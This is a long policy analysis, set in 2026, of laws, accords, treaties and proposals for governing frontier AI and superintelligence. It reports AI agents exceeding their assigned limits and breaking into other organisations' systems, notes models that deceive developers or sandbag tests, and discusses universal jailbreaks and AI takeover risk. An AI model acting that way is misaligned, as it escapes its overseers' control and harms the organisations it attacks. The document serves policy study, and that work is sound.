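| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for the companies involved. At their July 2026 rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $1 million about every five minutes. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion. The American laws depend much more on embarrassment and on whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects.

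### What the laws miss inside companies

All these laws are weakest, as Chan and colleagues noted, on the AI that companies use in their own research.

California's SB 53 does the most about risks from internal use. Large developers have to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any catastrophic risks from such use, normally every three months. The companies write the summaries themselves, and the state has no auditors to check them. Internal use can also grow a lot between summaries. Inc. Russia (2026), summarising a letter from the British institute to the prime minister, reports that in early 2026 each OpenAI researcher directed AI agents that did about half a working day's worth of work every day. Later in the year, the figure was nearly six working days. At that rate, the amount of AI labour per researcher roughly doubles between quarterly summaries.

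The European duties apply to models that companies place on the market. The code also calls for signatories to assess risks during development, but a developer that used a model only for its own research could argue that the Act didn't apply to it. According to Inc. Russia, the British institute warns that companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some.

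SB 53's incident reporting rules have a similar gap. A company has to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anybody may not meet either of these criteria, and lawyers could take longer than the 15 days allowed for reporting to settle whether it does.

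### July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had acted outside their assigned limits and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Nobody died and the direct damage was small, but the disclosures changed the politics of AI within weeks.

Burnham became Britain's prime minister that month. Shortly before, the journalist Manthorpe had found in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that his team did not see AI as a priority in itself. By the end of November, he was calling it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

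The break-ins were not the only cause of the political reaction. On 8 September a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and within days Amodei, Altman and Musk had called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. But some of the political reaction came before Coxon's warning. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter dated 4 September, the chair of the science committee asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the OpenAI incident. ExecutiveGov reports that ten members of the US House, from both parties, also cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up AI bills.

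This gives some support to people who thought governments would respond only after something went wrong. It also shows that the accident need not be a catastrophe. It is not yet clear whether the response will be good, because most of what followed is not yet law and much of it never will be.

| Measure | What it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Bill | Before a Congress unlikely to pass it |
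| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Bill from a backbench MP | Opposed by the government when it came up in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act (US) | Bill that Ro Khanna announced in September | No sign of passage |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment by six companies | First deadline on 31 December |
| A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Joint statement by leaders | Open to further signatures |
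| US–China talks | Dialogue | No published agreement on safety rules |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed G20 agreement | Target date of November 2027 |

### Three bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

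These penalties make the bill's definition of superintelligence important. According to a bill summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it can match *or* exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. This definition would extend the ban to AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that some systems already on sale meet it.

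The British bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it on 8 September. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The definition is closer to what people fear, and it wouldn't cover a harmless system that was good at everything. But nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower a government. The bill tries to get around this by having the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources that go into building such a system.

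More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was the wrong approach. Parliament had scheduled the main debate for 13 November, but a backbench bill that the government opposes has almost no chance of becoming law.

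Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, targeted the process that might lead to superintelligence. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that his Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that improve themselves recursively, or that change their own goals or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves. The agency would license the training of advanced models and put independent auditors inside every leading company. Khanna drew on advice from METR and MIRI.

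Unlike many AI rules, the ban would apply early enough to matter. But it is hard to define how much AI involvement counts as self-improvement. If the ban covers any model that does a large part of the work on its successor, it would halt what the leading companies do now. If it covers only work done without people, it would ban nothing yet, since Anthropic has not recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself. Regulators would have to draw a line between these extremes while AI's share of the work rose every month.

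### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with Elon Musk and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean any AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of protection: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also promised to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, which three of the companies had recently failed to do.

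The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government doesn't appoint the auditors and that the companies haven't agreed on a single testing method. A company can therefore shop around for a lenient auditor, as banks did for credit ratings before 2008. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the Accord as a shift away from the June order, under which the government itself was to examine models before release.

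Still, the Accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. It will be much harder for the public to learn whether an auditor found any problems than to see whether a company has named one.

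If Newsom had signed SB 1047, it would have required annual audits from January 2026, and the leading companies would have had auditors with a legal mandate several months before the July incidents. Those auditors might not have noticed problems with how the companies tested their models, but this is the clearest case of a government rejecting a measure as premature and then requesting it on a voluntary basis two years later.

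### Summits and statements

On 21 September, the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint statement initiated by Finland and Norway. In the text, reproduced in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies for independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and ask governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

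The leaders' calls are not binding, and the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign them (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). In terms of signatures, this is a step back from the Bletchley declaration, which both the United States and China signed. The content is stronger, though, because it includes a proposal for an institution with a role in verification, which the Bletchley declaration did not. In *Statement* (2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre welcomed the calls but thought the situation urgently required practical solutions.

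Trump told the UN General Assembly the next day that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI", according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. Yet his officials were discussing AI safety with China, and on 20 September the two sides considered a channel for communicating about AI concerns, The Jakarta Post reports. After Trump met Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, as Axios reported in September 2026.

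The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. A channel for incidents is still worth having. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the Chinese government would need to find out quickly that no American official had ordered it.

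Britain wants to turn such talks into an agreement. On 30 November, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong, developers tell governments and the public about the risks, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Hardly any government would object to these principles, so agreement on them is easier to reach but means less. It will be hard to agree on who may inspect whom.

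Time is also short. The G20 leaders won't meet under British chairmanship until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world can't wait that long to act. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. If it is right, AI may have taken over most AI research before the leaders sign any principles on human control.

### What the institutes could do by 2026

Burnham's proposal came directly from the AI Security Institute, which Britain founded in 2023 under a different name. On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The Straits Times quotes their view that "there is no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but stressed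 that they were highly uncertain.

Writing that letter took staff who understood the evidence, companies willing to share internal data, and several years of the institute's own measurements, which an institute founded in the summer of 2026 would not have had. Those measurements went into the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI completed under 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and about half of them in 2025, and the length of hacking task it could complete unaided was doubling every eight months. Without these measurements, nobody could have noticed that progress then sped up. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate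 without human control, Burnham warns*, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still.

There is also some evidence that the institute made AI safer. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any subject, and tells companies what it finds. Between two generations of models, the time its testers needed to find one rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. The companies were also working on the problem, so not all of the improvement was due to the institute. Its testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

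The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* discloses that AI agents the institute was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. The institute's security team contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, and the institute published a report a week later. The institute was commendably open, but the accident shows that government testers create some of the risk they study.

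Knowing about a danger did not protect Britain from it either. In late November, an attack that investigators think used AI tools forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The institute had by then been measuring AI's hacking ability for three years. It could warn ministers, but other departments had to act, and they were slow. Parliament has yet to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and Downing Street promises only to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

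The American institute has a budget of about $10 million a year, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report. That is an eighth of the British institute's budget and less than the $15 million that IFP estimated. The American institute has also changed its name twice since 2023. It was still useful in 2026, because the companies had a civilian office to tell, alongside the NSA, when their models found weaknesses in encryption.

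The harm from neglecting its AI testing institute was clearest when the government restricted new models in mid-2026 without a clear standard for approving them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, which Congress designed to keep technology away from foreign rivals. A well-funded institute with a published test might have told the company what to fix and how to get the models approved. The government might still have ignored the institute, since a president who distrusts an agency's advice doesn't have to take it.

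Britain and the United States make an imperfect comparison. Apart from Google DeepMind, Britain has no company as advanced as OpenAI or Anthropic, so it risks less by scrutinising AI companies, and the United States can also rely on the NSA. But both countries founded their institutes in the same year for much the same reasons, and Britain's, which had eight times the money, gave its government a usable warning.

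### Too weak or harmful

The AI safety laws passed so far haven't come close to destroying the American industry, as Trump says such rules would. The EU's duties had applied for eleven months and California's for six when OpenAI and Anthropic reached their $100 billion rate of revenue. Laws like these mostly require companies to write down and publish what they ought to be doing anyway. The sudden federal restrictions did more visible harm to American companies in 2026 than any of the state laws that opponents had warned about. A ban on advanced development, such as the Sanders bill, would cost far more, and the mild effects of disclosure laws are no evidence of what a ban would do.

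Another worry is that public institutes end up serving someone other than the public. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025 and gave it a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) warned that the government was turning to military uses of AI, which carry serious risks. The House of Commons letter concerns Matt Clifford, a former adviser to the prime minister on AI, who took a lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. The committee's chair called this "a clear conflict of interest".

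Those who think governments have done too little can point to Britain, where Labour has not passed the binding rules it promised before the 2024 election for the few companies that build the most powerful AI. More than a year after the election, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had not introduced a bill. The package that Burnham announced in November 2026 included a new Cabinet committee and £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but still no such bill. The institute plans to publish draft standards within weeks, but those will also be voluntary.

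In 2023 Sunak planned to understand AI first and regulate it later. Britain has done the first part well, but it still depends on companies for its information. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the parts it had removed from METR's report on the company's AI research. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, for the commercial reasons the company had already given. White accepted that withholding this material made METR's work hard for others to verify. In the same letter, White endorsed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which no government could enforce without this kind of information.

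## Which government measures make sense under uncertainty?

People have proposed many measures against the dangers of superintelligence, including a legal limit on the pace of AI research. The main proposals fall into four groups, which range from preparing without restricting anyone to putting the state in charge.

| Approach | What governments would do | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
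| Preparation | Collect information, hire experts and build tools for inspection | Officials will have time to act once the danger is clearer | Nobody acts, or the danger arrives first |
| Conditional limits | Restrict some AI research once it passes a threshold | Somebody can measure the threshold, and companies can't easily evade it | The threshold is in the wrong place, or a rival country ignores it |
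| Prohibition | Stop all work towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades | The United States and China agree, and inspectors can find hidden chips | A secret project continues, or the world gives up large benefits for nothing |
| State-run development | Replace private companies with a government project | The government can stay ahead and won't abuse the result | An arms race, an uncontrolled system or a seizure of power |

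### Preparing without restricting anyone

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, base their case for preparation on five assumptions. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution might arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody knows when it will come or how best to govern it. They also assume that it will eventually need some regulation, because it will have military uses, and that governments take a long time to learn how to govern it. If all five are true, they argue, a government should invest now in the ability to regulate well later, and leave companies almost unrestricted in the meantime.

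Bullock (2026) contrasts this with the precautionary principle and "permissionless innovation", under which the government only enforces existing laws and encourages voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock think permissionless innovation leaves too much to companies that would not bear most of the losses from a national disaster, and that the precautionary principle gives officials little idea of what to regulate.

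Their own list includes reporting duties, safe channels for whistleblowers, testing before release and security standards for model weights (the numbers in a trained model). They also want legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute, which would reduce the path dependence that worries Ball. But flexible definitions give officials more discretion, and the federal restrictions of June 2026 showed how badly discretion can work without a published standard.

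Winter and Bullock go too far in concluding that "virtually anything" a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth its cost. In the break-even example, a programme that cut the risk by too little was not worth its cost, however likely dangerous AI was. They also call the burden on companies negligible. That is fair for whistleblower protection, but their list includes mandatory government testing, which could delay a release.

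IFP is more selective. In its August 2026 report, it sets five criteria for any measure taken now:

- It should target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears.
- It should not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.
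- It should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Several of IFP's 23 recommendations clearly meet the third criterion, which makes them low-regret measures. Companies that make synthetic DNA would have to screen their customers and orders, and the government would spend $80 million a year on detecting new pathogens early. Both would help against an ordinary pandemic. CAISI would get staff inside the AI companies and a direct line to a senior official. It would also write guidelines for a period of extremely rapid progress, so that officials and companies had already thought through what to do once it began.

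Other recommendations are harder to call low-regret. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and is about eight months ahead. It thinks tighter chip controls, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones, might extend the lead to more than two years. A longer lead would give American companies time to be careful, but the proposal doesn't require them to use it that way, and China could easily see the controls as an attempt to win the race. IFP also wants the government to make power plants and data centres easier to build, which would help speed AI up, even though others of its 23 recommendations would prepare the country to slow it down.

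RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, recommends a strategy it calls "Freedom of Action". Clark, in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, explains that RAND compared seven possible strategies. They include American dominance, joint development with China, a worldwide moratorium and, if all else fails, hardened settlements where some people might survive. The best choice depends on five things that nobody knows:

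- how close the danger is
- whether people and very advanced AI can live together stably
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether governments can stop rival programmes by controlling technology

RAND therefore recommends spending on what many of the strategies would need, such as ways to see what developers are doing, tools for verifying agreements, regulators who understand AI, and plans for emergencies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, have a different emphasis. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose neither racing nor restricting the pace of AI development, and concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AI takes.

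Keeping every option open is hard because some options undermine others. A country that visibly prepares to dominate the world with AI will struggle to persuade China to develop AI jointly. Governments can also prepare for decades and never act, as many did on climate change. They can reduce that danger by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger which action.

### Limits that start at a threshold

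Chan and colleagues want governments to act before an intelligence explosion by finding out how far AI has taken over AI research, developing ways to steer and limit the process, and preparing society for the effects.

Governments would require companies to file standard reports. These would include many of the indicators that Toner and colleagues listed, such as how a company divides its research budget. Companies would also report who decides to give AI systems more internal work, who oversees them and what has gone wrong.

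IFP wants much of the same information but opposes a legal duty to disclose the research figures. It would rely on companies to publish them voluntarily, and limit legal duties to matters such as risk plans, incidents and whistleblower protection. Chan and colleagues have the better case. Even Anthropic, which has been unusually open, withheld most of what METR considered most useful. Confidential reports to a government would address most of the commercial objection.

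For steering, Chan and colleagues suggest limits on how fast capabilities may rise, isolated networks for some tests, and arrangements with data centres to pause one research job without shutting down everything else. For adapting, they suggest emergency plans, medical defences, and AI tools that would help the branches of government check one another. The medical defences would be useful even if every attempt to limit AI failed.

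IFP proposes an if-then rule for pacing AI development. Officials would specify which kinds of automated AI research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, to defences against AI, or to selling and applying the AI it already has. Progress could still be much faster than today. The aim is to prevent jumps as large as Claude Mythos from happening every day.

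The first difficulty is setting the threshold, which IFP leaves to future guidelines. Suppose the rule applies when a company's capability scores rise faster than some multiple of their old rate. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On that evidence, Anthropic had almost certainly crossed a threshold of 1.3 and almost certainly not reached one of 4, but nobody could say whether it had crossed one of 2. A regulator who waits for certainty will act late, while one who acts on the best estimate will sometimes restrict a company wrongly. The rule therefore has to specify both the threshold and how sure the regulator must be that a company has crossed it.

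Measuring what models can do is also difficult, because a company might train its models to do badly on the test. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that testers train the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out any hidden abilities, and use AI to search the company's research records for signs of cheating.

The group also describes four ways to enforce a limit inside the United States:

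| Rule | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Shares of computing power | For example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving AI | It gains most of its time early on, when time is less valuable |
| Older models only | Only AI that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
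| Risk limit | Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of catastrophe, which must stay below a maximum | It depends on the assessors' judgement |

IFP reports that leading companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, so the 5% share would cut the computing power they use for development by roughly 90% or more.

A company could try to disguise ordinary research as safety research. To deter this, the AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and most of the code, so a company would have to share any discovery it paid for with all its rivals. But this would also discourage companies from using their best secret methods in safety research, where those methods might be needed most. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the research proved useful.

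In principle, the group most favours the fourth option, a risk limit, because it rewards a company for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. As an example, the group suggests limiting each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover to an average of about 1% a month. If three companies ran that risk for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42%. The group admits that this is enormous, and compares it with American aviation rules, which allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours. It argues that the risk would be 75% at full speed, and that the United States can't slow down much further alone without falling behind China. These figures are only illustrative, but anyone who believed them would have strong reason to want measures much stricter than pacing.

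A risk limit is also easier to abuse than a fixed share of computing power. The same share applies to every company, so a government can't easily use it against one of them. Under a risk limit, the government could choose assessors who disliked a particular company, and nobody could prove that their estimates were biased.

Foreign competition limits how long a rule that binds only American companies could last. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, partly because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. That gives the United States some room to slow down alone. Axios reported in July that the group would like to spread development over a decade, which is longer than the United States could manage alone. The group also argues that racing may achieve little while security is poor, because China could steal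 a powerful model soon after an American company trained it.

The group agrees that strict limits should begin when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than give up AI. Members' median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about how good it would be to start strict limits today, but all of them want a moderate trial now so that officials can learn how to do it.

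Ending a limit could also be dangerous, because chips would keep accumulating while it was in force and companies might use them all at once when it ended. A research agenda that Clark summarises therefore includes the questions of how officials would know a limit had served its purpose and whether they should lift it in stages.

### Checking how other people use their chips

A government can enforce a limit on its own companies with auditors, whistleblowers and heavy penalties, but it has much less power over a foreign data centre. Tracking computer hardware is one way round this, because training advanced AI takes thousands of specialised chips. Few companies can make these chips, and large numbers of them use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and check what they are doing, though they can't see ideas or count copies of a program.

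IFP describes several methods that would reveal little else about the work:

- Meters outside the machines record power use and similar signals, which can help show whether chips are training a new model or running an existing one.
- Secure components in the chips confirm particular facts about how somebody has used them.
- Inspectors rerun a small random sample of the work and check that the results match.
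- A trusted AI system reads the secret records, reports only whether anyone broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Random checks can expose a forbidden project even if inspectors rerun only a small share of computing jobs. If they rerun 1% of all jobs and the project needs 300 jobs, the chance that none of them is checked is only about 5%. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about. Intelligence agencies would have to look for the rest with satellites, spies and sales records.

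None of these methods is ready. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on them. It proposes a contest in which teams receive small groups of chips, make mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. Project Vela, which the United States ran to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test treaty, is a precedent.

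Until such tools exist, countries that wanted a reliable agreement would probably have to conduct large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Anyone who wants to limit the pace of development rather than halt it completely therefore has a particular reason to fund verification early.

### Prohibition

Prohibition would limit how far AI may advance, rather than how fast. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four futures: an international halt, an American government project, light regulation like today's, and a stand-off in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI. They rate only the halt as low in risk from loss of control, misuse and war. These ratings are their own judgements, and the rating for the halt assumes that it works.

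Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have since drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and below the 4 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that anyone can download. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as self-driving cars.

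Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would need roughly two to four years to perform 10^24 operations.

Counting chips would not be enough, because more efficient software would erode these limits as it does SB 53's threshold. If efficiency kept tripling each year, then in a little over four years developers could do with 10^22 operations what takes 10^24 today, and no one would be monitoring them. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI more capable. Governments would enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They dislike restricting research but see no alternative.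 The ban would last until alignment researchers had a long record of success, which could take decades.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded ControlAI, urges governments to act at once rather than wait for another warning shot. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June, Miotti argues that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, concludes that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition to ban it everywhere.

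The appeal to a common interest works only on leaders who think that nobody could control a superintelligence. A leader who expects to control it has an incentive to sign a treaty and then cheat. Evidence about whether alignment is working might therefore do more to support a treaty than evidence about how powerful AI will become.

Enforcement could also become dangerous. The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that built superintelligence anyway, but Scher and colleagues allow countries to escalate to other means of stopping it. A war over a suspected data centre is a serious risk, particularly if the suspicion is wrong.

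The benefits lost to a ban could be very large. Existing AI would remain, but new general systems that might have found cures or cheaper energy would not appear, perhaps for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this loss and argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. Their argument is strong if the ban removes most of the risk, but much weaker if it only moves the work to a less careful country.

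A ban would also give governments the power to track chips and watch researchers, and some would misuse it. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of one to ten people. That reply works if superintelligence is near, but if superintelligence is impossible, the world would have accepted the surveillance for nothing.

Ball raised a different objection to a 2025 petition for a ban that would last until superintelligence was safe. According to Marketing AI Institute's summary, Ball argues that nobody can prove a superintelligence is safe without building one, so governments would need an approved place to build it, and would then control superintelligence in addition to the armies and police they already have. The draft treaty partly supports this argument, because one of its possible conditions for lifting the ban is a globally monitored project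 to develop AI. A permanent ban, like the one in Senator Sanders's bill, avoids this problem but permanently gives up the benefits of superintelligence.

### Letting the state build it

Some people want the government to control development from the start. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. As Winter and Bullock summarise it, the US government would eventually have to bar private companies from working on the most powerful AI and run its own version of the Manhattan Project.

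A single US government project would end the race between American companies. One organisation could apply the same safeguards everywhere and guard the models more closely. But Barnett and Scher point out that the project would also have to stay ahead of other countries without provoking a war, keep its systems under control, turn its technical lead into lasting security, and not become a means for somebody to seize power. They rate the risks of war, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule as high. Authoritarian rule is especially hard to guard against, because the government would be inspecting itself, probably in secret.

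In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that countries would sabotage any rival that seemed about to gain control of the world through AI, and that the threat of sabotage could deter everyone from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A RAND analyst disputes this in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. These are good reasons not to rely on sabotage to slow AI development. They don't make a national project safe, since a frightened government might attack even if the attack was unlikely to work.

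Governments can get some of the benefits without taking over. IFP recommends a highly secure government computing centre to which companies could move a dangerous model in an emergency. RAND estimates that a first version would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. The company would still own the model, and other companies would continue their work.

### Four measures in three worlds

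In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi observes that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually stem from different expectations of how fast AI will progress. One way to see which measures have a value that depends on the speed of progress is to imagine a government adopting each one in 2027 in three worlds. If nobody intervenes, superintelligence arrives in 2028 in the first world, in 2045 in the second, and never in the third.

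The scores below run from −2 (much worse than doing nothing) to +2 (much better). They are rough judgements, and the reasons matter more than the numbers. The pacing threshold is an American rule that auditors enforce, and the ban is a treaty like the one MIRI proposes.

| Measure | Arrives in 2028 | Arrives in 2045 | Never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | +1: officials get some warning, but information alone stops nothing | +1: officials gain years of data and practice, though the forms will need rewriting | 0: small costs and some useful reports of security problems |
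| Public testing institute | +1: it can advise ministers, but a new one would barely have hired its staff | +2: it has time to build expertise and improve its tests | +1: it still finds weaknesses that help hackers and makers of weapons |
| Pacing threshold | +2: it could gain up to a year when time is most valuable | 0: inspectors gain practice, but the threshold may restrict the wrong research | −1: it slows useful research to prevent something that can't happen |
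| Ban | +2 if it holds, −1 if only careful countries obey | −1: it gives up many years of benefits that a later ban would have allowed | −2: it gives up better AI and expands surveillance for nothing |

In the third possible world, a law that banned only superintelligence would not restrict anyone, because nobody could build one. The −2 comes from the limits on training and research that governments would need to enforce the law.

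Averaging the scores, weighted by how likely each world is, changes the order of the measures. The last two columns show a ban with an even chance of holding in the 2028 world and one that is certain to hold.

| Chance of 2028, 2045 and never | Reporting | Institute | Pacing | Ban, even chance | Ban, certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 50%, 50% | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | −0.85 | −0.4 |
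| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

Reporting and testing score higher than doing nothing in every row, so people can support them without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. On these scores, pacing is worthwhile only if superintelligence arriving in 2028 is more than half as likely as it never arriving. The value of a ban depends on both timing and whether countries would obey it. Even for someone who is 80% sure of 2028, a ban has little benefit if, half the time, only careful countries obey it.

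A five-point scale is too narrow to reflect how bad extinction would be. If a ban that held in 2028 scored +20 instead of +2, even the ban with a 50% chance of holding would score 1.85 in the middle row, more than any other measure there. But pacing would also deserve a higher score if it prevented some of the same deaths. The choice between a ban and pacing then depends on how much each would reduce the risk, which was also the least certain number in the break-even example.

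In the table, each measure takes effect immediately, but governments can prepare a limit years before they apply it. Verification tools would be valuable in both worlds where superintelligence arrives, and they take a long time to develop, so the case for starting on them depends much less on the arrival date than the case for a ban does. That date matters most for deciding when to apply a limit.

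Some limits partly adjust to the pace of AI progress. The AI Futures Project points out that its rule about older models would have a larger effect if AI improved very quickly, because a nine-month-old model would be far behind the newest one. If progress were slow, the two would be similar and the rule would be a small burden. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming could therefore accept the rule more easily than a fixed cap. The rule would still be a large burden at the pace of 2026, when Anthropic's newest models could do far more of its research than its models from nine months earlier.
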